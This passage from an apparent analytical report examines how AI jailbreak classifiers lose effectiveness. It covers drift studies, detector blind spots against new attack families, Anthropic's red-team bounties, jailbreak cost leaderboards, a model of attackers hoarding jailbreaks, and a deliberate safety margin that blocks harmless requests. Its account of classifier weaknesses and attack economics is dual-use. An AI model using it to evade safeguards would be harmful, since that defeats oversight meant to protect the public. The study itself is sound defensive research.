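The two assumptions cannot both hold for long. The doubling time is closer to what a defender needs to know, which is how many jailbreaks get through. No developer would keep a classifier until it missed half of all jailbreaks, so estimating when that would happen has little practical use. If a service received 1,000 jailbreaks a day, this classifier would have missed two a day at the start and 55 a day by the end. The share it caught fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%, so a developer who watched only that figure might conclude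 that little had changed.

Each miss can also lead to more misses, because people share the jailbreaks that work. In the dataset, a prompt's popularity depends on how well it worked against ChatGPT in 2023. On a service that used this classifier, users would instead recommend the prompts it missed to each other, so those prompts would probably make up a growing share of attempts.

The doubling time is much less certain than the half-life. Four weeks of the dataset contain roughly 370 jailbreaks, so the starting miss rate of 0.2% represents less than one missed prompt. If the true starting rate had been 0.5%, the doubling time would be 2.6 months, while the half-life would only rise from 9.5 years to 10.1. The final miss rate of 5.5% represents about 20 prompts, all of which could have used one popular wrapper that the classifier did not recognise.

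The miss rate probably rose quickly in the first few months and more slowly afterwards, rather than doubling at a steady pace. Steady doubling from 0.2% to 5.5% would give an average miss rate of about 1.6% over the nine months, and a straight-line rise would give 2.9%, but Piet and colleagues report an average of 4.2%, give or take two points. A fast early rise would also fit with a website that stopped adding prompts in May. Extending the doubling into 2024 would be a mistake, because at that pace the classifier would have missed every jailbreak within another eight months, and nothing in the data suggests that.

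The classifier lost about five percentage points in nine months, and much of the loss probably came early. The paper describes the drift as slow, and it was slow enough that the same classifier, retrained weekly on its own labels, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at the 0.1% rate.

### How much depends on the classifier

The choice of classifier affected the miss rate more than nine months of ageing did. Averaged over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 1%, the fully fine-tuned model missed 2.0% of jailbreaks, a version with only a final classification layer trained missed 3.6%, and a model about a third of the size missed 6.5%. The team concluded that smaller models cope less well with drift. That may be right, but the averages alone can't show whether the smaller models declined faster or were worse from the start.

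The amount of training data mattered only at stricter thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate, the frozen classifier missed 2.0% whether it was trained on one week of data or a month. At a 0.3% false positive rate, it missed 4.5% with one week of data and 3.1% with a month.

The team also tested PromptGuard, a small detector that Meta offers for general use, and it missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at the 1% rate. Meta released PromptGuard in 2024, after all the jailbreaks in the dataset had circulated, so these misses are not evidence of decay, though they are sometimes taken as such. The likelier reasons are its size, at 86 million parameters, and its training data, which did not come from this dataset. PromptGuard also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and the average jailbreak collected by Shen and colleagues had 555, so the team had to split long prompts and score each piece separately.

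Classifiers already on the market in 2023 did worse still. When Shen and colleagues added three of them to GPT-3.5, the best, OpenAI's moderation service, lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate by only nine percentage points, and the others lowered it by two or three. These were general filters for harmful content or rule-breaking requests, and the team thought the filters were limited by their training data. The classifier that Piet and colleagues trained on a month of real jailbreaks looks very good by comparison, even nine months later.

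### Attacks of a kind missing from the training data

That good result depended on the new jailbreaks resembling the old ones. Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of automated attack that were not in the dataset. One usually adds readable text to a harmful request, and the other adds strings that often look like gibberish. The team generated 1,600 prompts of the first kind and 1,200 of the second, and about three quarters of them drew a harmful answer from the model under test.

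The trained classifier flagged 10% of the successful prompts of the first kind and 14% of the second. Among all prompts, successful or not, it flagged 9% and 12%. Unlike the frozen version, this was the one the team kept retraining on 2023 traffic, but the retraining had not prepared it for attacks that were absent from that traffic.

All these prompts contained openly harmful requests, so the classifier could in principle have caught them by their content. But it seems to have learned mainly what the human-written wrappers of 2023 looked like. That would explain why it did well when wrappers changed gradually but badly when they changed completely.

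If a classifier misses 0.2% of familiar jailbreaks and 90% of an unfamiliar kind, its overall miss rate would reach 5.5% once the unfamiliar kind makes up 6% of all jailbreaks. A new family could therefore raise the miss rate as much in the week it becomes popular as nine months of gradual drift did in 2023.

Newer tests by Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, then tested it on twelve jailbreak families. The probe did very well on held-out examples from the same dataset as its training prompts, but at a false positive budget of 1% it caught an average of 19% to 42% of jailbreaks across the families, depending on the language model. None of the other internal detectors in the study did better than 42%.

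The averages hid some near-total failures. On three of the four language models, even with a 5% budget, the probe caught at most 0.2% of the prompts in one family of jailbreaks, which adds machine-generated strings to a request. A much cruder detector, which only measures how improbable a text looks, caught every prompt in that family on three of the models but did poorly against fluent jailbreaks. Neither detector is enough on its own, and testing the probe on familiar examples would not have revealed this weakness.

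A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how much of a single jailbreak family a detector catches. On one model, another detector caught 11% of that same family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. Similar prompts tend to get similar scores, so a whole family can fall just above or just below the threshold. A classifier may therefore stop catching a family all at once, even if its average performance declines smoothly.

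*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some of the classifiers had been trained on the published prompts, 500 of which users had shared in 2022 and 2023.

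This comparison doesn't measure ageing, because there were few new prompts and they also differed in kind, with many presenting a harmful request as business or research. But it does matter for how developers should check an old classifier, because a good score on prompts that have been public for two years may show only that the classifier has memorised them.

### How far the 2023 result carries

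The figure of five points in nine months comes from the first full year of public jailbreaking. The dataset covers only single-message jailbreaks written by hand, so it leaves out much of what has become common since, including multi-turn escalation, split tasks and automated search. It also excludes prompts that served only one purpose, and Piet and colleagues expect that these and multi-turn attacks might drift differently. It contains no adaptive attacks, because the team built its classifier after users had written the prompts.

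The choice of base model may also have helped the classifier. Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, and the model's general training data could easily have included online discussions of jailbreaks from later in 2023. A classifier actually frozen in March 2023 would have used an older model not trained on such text, and its performance might have declined faster.

The harmless prompts in the test may also have been too easy to classify. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks often resemble ordinary role-play prompts. Piet and colleagues left out the harmless prompts in Shen's collection because many were role-play and did not represent normal chatbot use. That choice is reasonable for a general assistant, but on a service where people mainly write fiction or play games, keeping false positives at 0.1% would probably mean missing more jailbreaks.

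Most of these limits suggest that a frozen classifier would do worse in practice than it did in the study. But a missed jailbreak does not always cause harm. Of the jailbreaks that the study's retrained classifier missed, 43% did not produce a harmful answer, either because the main model refused or because the request was mild.

### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on more recent traffic. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites the original measurement as evidence that detectors degrade as attacks change, but does not measure the decline again. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran hundreds of tests of alarms for changing traffic. These tests mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones and checked whether the alarm went off, so they don't measure how fast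 a classifier loses accuracy.

The closest recent counterpart is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which follows a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026. Between April and June, the company identified 15 new threats that required an update. The paper examines six of them: three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects that the classifier had not covered.

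It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct, on a scale up to 100. The original version scored 58 to 84 on the three jailbreak techniques and 22 to 61 on the three new subjects. It scored 77 to 94 on six general safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have seen little sign of a problem.

The classifier also failed in two ways. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, one of the new subjects. When users framed requests as role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. A static classifier can therefore obstruct legitimate users as well as let more jailbreaks through. Piet and colleagues could not have seen a rise in false positives in their main results, because they compared miss rates at a fixed false positive rate.

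Finding 15 new threats in about three months doesn't necessarily show faster decay than losing five points in nine months, because the two studies count different things. Sangfor selected threats that had got past its classifier, and the paper does not report how common they were in the traffic. Piet and colleagues averaged over all the jailbreaks in their dataset, most of which the classifier already recognised. A classifier can have several serious gaps and still catch 95% of jailbreaks if few people use those gaps.

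This also makes the decline hard to notice in a running service. As Leong points out, a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error message. The jailbreaks it misses look like ordinary requests in its records until somebody labels them correctly, which may take days or weeks.

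## How long deployed classifiers have held against determined testers

Nobody in the 2023 data was trying to beat the classifier that Piet and colleagues trained. Developers and research institutes pay testers to attack classifiers so they can learn how well they hold up against deliberate attempts. Anthropic has published an unusually long record of such tests for two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers.

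### Classifiers trained from written rules

The name comes from the written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category and then answered them, and another model removed any refusals.

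The team then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. It also described known techniques to a language model and had the model invent new attempts, some very long or spread over several messages. To limit false positives, the team added harmless requests from contractors.

The classifier that reads answers has to decide before the answer is complete, because users see the text as the model writes it. The team therefore trained it to predict, after every token, whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful. Training minimised this quantity:

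loss = λ · L + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate of y after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L is the next-token prediction loss, which steadies training, and λ sets its weight.

Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved performance on jailbreaks that were not in the training data, which matters because a deployed defence will face new wording.

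### The 2025 version under attack

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on thousands of jailbreaks prepared in advance. The classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. The team had kept the techniques in this test out of the training data, so the result is much better than that of Piet and colleagues, whose classifier caught 10% to 14% of unfamiliar attacks. A likely reason is that training on a list of forbidden subjects teaches a classifier to recognise harmful content however it is disguised.

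The 4.4% figure may make the classifiers look slightly better than they are. All the attempts concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, and the team chose its blocking thresholds partly by how well they worked on its own collection of jailbreaks. The prompts were also written in advance, so testers couldn't revise them after being blocked.

Anthropic ran two large tests with human testers. In the first, a bug bounty, about 183 people spent two months attacking an early prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants had to get answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. They submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and none answered all ten.

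The team thinks the best reports mainly exploited the grading, for example by getting the model to write long answers that picked up points through volume. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot. The team reduced refusals before the second test, a public demonstration from February 3 to 10, 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, across more than 300,000 chats, trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was borderline universal. They used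 familiar techniques, including encodings, role-play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words.

Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, so it is one of the clearest public tests of a static defence under adaptive attack. The defence lasted less than a week. The test was in one way easier for attackers than real life, because an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a novice with bad intentions would have to try the instructions to find out.

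The 3,700 hours are the combined total for all testers, about 11 hours per person, and one skilled attacker would need far fewer. Anthropic later had testers attack a rebuilt version of the same design, and they found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each.

### The 2026 version

For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues adopted the combined classifier described earlier, which they call an "exchange classifier". It was meant to stop attacks that scatter a harmful request through harmless text or disguise the answer.

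These attacks made the model's answers less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less. Timm and colleagues also cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so defenders can't count on it.

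The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, the team first screened all traffic with a small classifier, which the final design replaced with a linear probe. The probe needs almost no extra computing because it reuses numbers the main model already produces. In a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier. The final score for those exchanges was a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so in tests the combination did better than either alone.

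Training the probe raised a difficulty. A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, but its label applies to the whole text, so a simple training method would teach the probe to suspect harmless openings. The team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave position k this weight in the loss:

wₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the averaged score. Positions that the probe already rates as harmful carry most of the weight. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening correctly at little cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer costs it a great deal.

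Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as high-risk if it answers more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Their testers attacked four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Of these, answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 |
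| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 |

The final design saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the main model. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but the original rate of 0.38% comes from only 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt 2025 design in the table.

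The gain in robustness is less certain than the last row suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours. If the final design were as easy to break as the 2025 design, chance would produce a split at least as favourable as 13 to 1 about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce a difference that large from the 2025 design less than 5% of the time. However, the test questions and rewards changed between rounds, so the comparison isn't exact.

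The zeros in the last column also depend on who was testing. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 Davies and colleagues published an automated attack that broke two deployed classifiers.

### A fortyfold difference, and what caused it

AISI has tested systems from several developers, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The expert work needed to find one rose about fortyfold within six months, from 10 minutes on one system to more than 7 hours on another. The testers were looking for a technique that made the model comply with a high share of requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The final attacks worked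 about equally well on both systems.

The 10 minutes and the 7 hours measure rather different things. Davies, who works on AISI's testing, explains that a public attack the team already knew was enough for the older system, so the first figure is roughly the time it takes to try a known technique, while the second is the time it takes to develop a new one. Two systems are also too few to show a trend. AISI's results don't support forecasting a fortyfold rise every six months, which would put the next figure at about 280 hours and the one after that at more than a year of continuous work.

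AISI doesn't judge whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them, so a system that takes seven hours to break isn't necessarily forty times safer.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to money and effort. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a standard measure of model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Better evidence comes from a single model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both cases, but its developer had built special defences against biological misuse. Across developers, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

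More capable models are probably a little harder to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues observe that models generally resist jailbreaks better when they reason longer before answering, since they have more chance to notice the attempt. But they too credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. A developer that neglects its safeguards therefore can't expect its next model to make up for it.

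### FAR.AI's leaderboard, July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the gap between developers in resistance to jailbreaks had become very wide. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had fixed the weakness Amazon reported.

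Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are harmful whatever reason the user gives, and half were openly malicious. The team tried each of its 1,500 combinations of techniques on eight requests in a domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

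Three automated judges scored every answer. One rated how fully the model had complied, another whether the answer addressed the request, and the third how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if all three scores were high enough. Staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones.

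The judges missed so many successful attempts that the 75% requirement is stricter than it looks. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked every time would score only about 76%. In biology, where the judges missed a third, it would score 67% and fail. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the same judges recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Even so, the counts for the weaker models are probably too low, and FAR.AI's failure to find any biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems.

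The zero results for the strongest models are more believable. Staff read 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both earlier models from the same developers, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second look.

The dollar figures need some care. The $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages, FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figure of more than $14,000 for the other two models comes from a different calculation. It imagines an attacker who tries each technique on a few requests, tests only the promising ones in full, and stops at the first success:

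cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per technique × techniques tried before one works

By this calculation, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in each of the four domains where FAR.AI succeeded, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. The strong models therefore cost at least 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. Both gaps are still very large, but the one for Gemini is well short of the "over a hundredfold" in FAR.AI's summary.

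The lower limit for the strong models mainly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. It is $14,200 for every model and domain where no attack succeeded, including biology on the two weak models. After 1,000 random combinations have failed, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. With more than 100 million possible combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work.

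FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, and describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Even so, the results have made some people more optimistic about defence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against misuse. Davies was still more cautious at the end of 2025. In two years of testing, each advance by defenders had led his team to build more sophisticated attacks, and he expected that to continue.

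### Gray Swan's results, November 2026

The newest large set of results comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which model they face. In the latest, from November 16 to 27, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

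If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker would need 231 messages for a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and 6 for Nemotron. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and reuse what works. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything, but they averaged 133 successes each. The average rate is therefore too high for a beginner and too low for the best participants.

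Gray Swan also runs its own private tests, which measure the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations. Among the models tested in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that some models had no universal jailbreak. An attack that succeeds once in 35 attempts can draw out an occasional harmful answer, but a novice who needs dozens of reliable answers would struggle to use it. The two organisations also tested different models. Nobody can convert one measure into the other, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them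 across models.

### Why effort tells more than days since launch

The number of days a new model lasts before someone jailbreaks it is a poor guide to the strength of its defences, because it depends on how many people were trying. In Anthropic's own tests, the prototype held for two months and the public demonstration for five days, a twelvefold difference. The hours of work that went into the two tests were much closer, at about 4,700 and 3,700.

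The safeguards may also change during those days. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its biology test changed from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers were adjusting the safeguards. The number of days since launch therefore reflects both how strong the first classifier was and how quickly developers made later repairs.

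Hours and dollars are better measures, but neither is a fixed unit. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". An expert with automated tools gets more done in an hour than a volunteer, and as AI models become better attackers, the human hours needed may fall even if the classifier stays the same. FAR.AI's dollar figures cover access to the model but not the attacker's time or the cost of building the toolkit, so they are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices.

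Thirty hours of skilled work would discourage most people who want one harmful answer, but it is a small delay for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

### Why the best systems say little about the rest

The long hold times come from a few developers' models and cover only a few subjects. Results elsewhere are much worse. When Cisco ran multi-message attacks on 15 closed models in the spring of 2026, its success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%.

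In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that attacks needing little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. But in the MLCommons tests, the same model gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The two teams used different techniques and requests, so a model can do well on average across many known techniques and still fail almost every time against one of them.

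Rankings can also change within months. In August the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own index, much as FAR.AI had. A later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, ahead of several Claude models. F5's index covers common attacks in general, so Grok 4.7 may still be weak on the subjects FAR.AI tested. But a developer can evidently improve quickly once it tries, which fits Davies's view that investment matters most.

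### What the public record leaves out

All these results come from people who agreed to report what they found, but not all of their findings are public. AISI has shared most of its results only with governments and AI companies, and FAR.AI gives its unredacted report only to selected organisations. Anthropic's bug bounty also gave participants little reason to look for stronger jailbreaks, because it paid for answers with half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

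Attackers who tell nobody are a larger gap. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* tries to work out how long such an attacker would hold a jailbreak back. It combines the decay formula given earlier, with a half-life of h months, with the assumption that a working jailbreak gains one unit of value each time model capability doubles, which takes t months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

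U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/t)

An extra month of waiting raises the value by a proportion 1/(t + Δ) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of about ln 2/h. The best delay is where the two are equal:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − t, or zero if that is negative

The essay uses 4.3 months for t, which is how long the length of software tasks that AI can complete has taken to double. If h is 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months.

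| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The half-life in the last row comes from software. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that an undisclosed software flaw survives for a median of about five years before somebody else finds and discloses it. Nobody has a comparable figure for jailbreaks. Because the answer depends so heavily on h, the model shows only that waiting could be rational, not whether attackers are waiting.

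The 13-month figure is also less precise than it looks. If the half-life is a year, an attacker who waited only six months would get 1.7 times the value of immediate use, which is most of the possible gain.

The assumption about value matters even more. If the benefit stops growing after one doubling, perhaps because the model can already do everything the attacker needs, the best delay falls from 13 months to 4.3. If the benefit instead doubles each time capability does, waiting is always better as long as h is longer than t, so the attacker never uses the jailbreak. The essay notes that its assumption of straight-line growth could be wrong in either direction.

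The model also assumes a very patient attacker, but criminals need income, and groups break up or get caught. If a payoff loses half its value to the attacker every d months, the effective half-life h′ satisfies 1/h′ = 1/h + 1/d. If h and d are both 12 months, h′ is 6 months and the best delay drops to 4.4 months. If d is 4 months instead, the attacker should act almost at once.

A steady half-life is also doubtful. The prompts that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 kept working almost as well for three months, and then most failed, probably after a single change by OpenAI. New models often come with new safeguards, so a jailbreak may be most likely to fail just when the model the attacker is waiting for is released. This makes waiting less attractive than the formula suggests.

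The formula also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. If a few careful uses wouldn't expose it, the attacker could benefit now and again later. Defenders would then have some chance of noticing those uses, whereas an unused jailbreak leaves no trace in the records.

There is little direct evidence of hoarding. The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups hoard jailbreaks, by analogy with stockpiles of software flaws. Most people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 were amateurs who posted once and had little reason to wait.

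Hoarding a jailbreak also makes sense only if a replacement is hard to find, which the model doesn't account for. At FAR.AI's price of $58, an attacker doesn't need to save a jailbreak for Grok 4.5. One that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be much harder to replace, so an attacker would have more reason to keep it. Public tests are therefore most likely to miss withheld jailbreaks for the models that do best in those tests.

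## From a reported jailbreak to a repaired classifier

After learning of a jailbreak, a developer has to judge how serious it is, retrain or adjust a classifier, and check that the new version works. Most of this happens in private. The repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an exception, because a dispute with the US government put most of the dates on record.

### How the Fable 5 repair unfolded

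Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent the public from using those abilities. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

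Almost at once, on June 10, a red-teamer known as Pliny the Liberator announced that his team had got past Fable 5's classifiers, according to Arms Cyber. Anthropic disputed this within days. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports the company's position that the demonstration did not bypass the classifiers at all. That is possible, since the classifiers cover only certain kinds of request, and the model could give an alarming answer to another kind without a bypass. At the end of June, Anthropic described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor, but the repair it announced at that time dealt with a different finding.

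That finding came from researchers at Amazon. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) adds that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model or Mythos 5. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

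The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, the day Anthropic announced a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The repair took about three weeks, though neither its start nor its end can be dated exactly. Anthropic gives no date for Amazon's report. If Amazon made it between the launch and the government's order, 18 to 21 days passed before Anthropic announced the fix. Engineering took only part of that time. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and officials then had to be satisfied with the result. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary,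 Howard Lutnick, on the weeks spent working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The new classifier may have been ready well before June 30.

The time to repair also differs from the time the jailbreak was usable. Because Anthropic took the model offline, anyone who knew Amazon's technique had about three days to use it on Fable 5. If the model had stayed up, they would have had about three weeks.

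### How serious the finding was

The government had some grounds for alarm. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and a source that the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" had got past them within days. According to CNAS, Anthropic had already disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours, and had extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

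Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models on the same material, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities particular to Mythos 5.

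This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about how much the technique could unlock. To find that out, a tester would need to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos 5 can find, but the comparisons Anthropic describes cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the rest. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Exploit development is listed under "high-risk dual use" activities, which the company intends to block for now, while finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is in a lower category. By that list, most of what Amazon obtained was low-risk, but the one answer containing exploit code was arguably of a kind the classifiers should have blocked.

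Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for paying people to report software flaws, also thought the finding minor and argued that the export controls harmed US cyber defence. Willison (2026) cites her as confirming that the supposed jailbreak was little more than an ordinary request to fix something. Her view has some weight that Anthropic's lacks, because she had no model of her own to defend. But if such an ordinary request was enough, many people could have found it by accident, and a classifier could hardly block it without also getting in the way of programmers.

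The two sides also disagreed about speed. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic had at most about three days from the launch, which is very little time to retrain and test a classifier. Switching the model off was probably the only complete response available. Anthropic saw no need for that, since at that stage it described the evidence it had received as merely verbal.

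CNAS mainly criticizes the government, which had no settled procedure for such a case. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and grade the risk before anyone chooses a response. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. In June, the company under suspicion ran the comparison with other models itself, after the shutdown. CAISI did test both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that its researchers found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

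### The safety margin and what the repair cost

To see why the new classifier gets in the way of ordinary programming, it helps to look at how Anthropic drew the line in the first place. Its list sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
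| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

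The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. It covers much of the low-risk group and some of the benign one. Anthropic needs this buffer because a classifier never places its boundary exactly where the developer wants it, and a jailbreak in effect pushes a request across that boundary. If the margin is wide, a small push gets the user only an answer that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 fall within this margin.

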